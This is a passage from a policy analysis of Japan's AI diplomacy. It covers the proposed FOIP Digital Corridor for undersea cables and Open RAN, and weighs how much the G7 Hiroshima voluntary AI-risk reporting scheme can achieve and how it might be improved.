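The "free and open Indo-Pacific" has been a central part of Japan's foreign policy since 2016, when Shinzo Abe was prime minister. It promotes the rule of law, free trade and freedom of navigation from Africa's east coast to the Pacific. Later governments have adjusted the policy but kept its name.

Takaichi presented her changes in Hanoi on 2 May 2026. She said countries urgently needed communications networks able to carry the large amounts of data AI requires, and proposed the FOIP Digital Corridor, named after the policy's English initials. Japan would help Indo-Pacific countries build undersea cables, satellite links and all-optical networks, which carry data as light from end to end. It would also promote Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks in which equipment from different makers works together, so an operator can replace one supplier without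 replacing the whole network.

The communications ministry has requested 23.2 billion yen for the corridor in the fiscal 2027 budget, but parliament has yet to approve the request. The amount is more than two and a half times what Japan's AISI received in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. Cables and mobile networks cost far more than researchers, so the difference doesn't prove that Takaichi considers safety less important.

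The corridor would have some security benefits, because a country with several cables and suppliers is less exposed to sabotage or to pressure from a single foreign company. But better cables would also carry attackers' traffic, and they would not help developers control their models. When Takaichi linked AI cooperation to an "evolved" Indo-Pacific policy on 9 November, the best-developed part of that policy dealt with AI's infrastructure and barely addressed the two dangers she had just named.

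### What voluntary reporting can achieve

Supporters of the Hiroshima process see the reports as a foundation for later rules. An OECD article likens them to large banks' standard risk disclosures and argues that governments can collect, compare and build on them. Writing a report also helps companies, because they have to establish who is responsible for each risk and may find risks that nobody is managing. Customers can use the reports when choosing a supplier.

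Climate reporting offers some support for this view. Companies first disclosed their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently, then a common format developed, and some governments later made reporting compulsory. After Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers, according to a study that Saeri and colleagues cite. The example shows that voluntary reports can prepare the way for effective rules, but because the cut followed a legal requirement, it gives no reason to expect the same result from voluntary reports alone.

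Saeri and colleagues call the Hiroshima scheme "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". The lack of verification is a serious problem for the dangers Takaichi named, since an ordinary reader cannot test a developer's claim about its internal controls. The reports also come out once a year, so they could help a government judge a developer's general habits but could not warn anyone during an incident.

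Verification could drive companies away, and participation is already limited. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the scheme had filed reports by the time of Bogen and colleagues' review. Some participants objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested scoring the reports. The risk of losing participants is a good reason not to demand a full audit from a ten-person company, but a weaker reason to exempt the few developers whose models can break into well-defended networks.

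Wide membership has a similar drawback. The Friends Group has far more governments than the six on the Canadian list of Paris Call signatories, partly because membership requires much less of them. China is also not a member. Masaaki Taira, a former Japanese minister for digital affairs and cybersecurity, warned in June that openness could not balance innovation and safety without global rules that included China (Taira (2026), in *From Hiroshima to the AI Age*).

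Japan's closeness to Washington is easier to defend. The Trump administration rejects global regulation of AI, but the United States belongs to the G7, whose digital ministers praised the revised reporting scheme in a joint declaration in May. Leading American developers also file reports under the scheme. A stricter Japanese proposal might have lost that support, and an arrangement on frontier models without American companies would achieve little. But Japan's main AI initiative depends on a group that the United States will chair in 2027, when Washington could easily drop the subject.

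Japan could still make the Hiroshima reports more useful without a new treaty. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose whether outsiders have audited any part of a report, who did so and what they found. They also suggest that governments consider the reports when they buy AI systems. Japan could start by doing this with the suppliers of GENAI, the government's own AI system. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to external audits under the White House accord, so publishing the main findings in their next reports would take little extra work.
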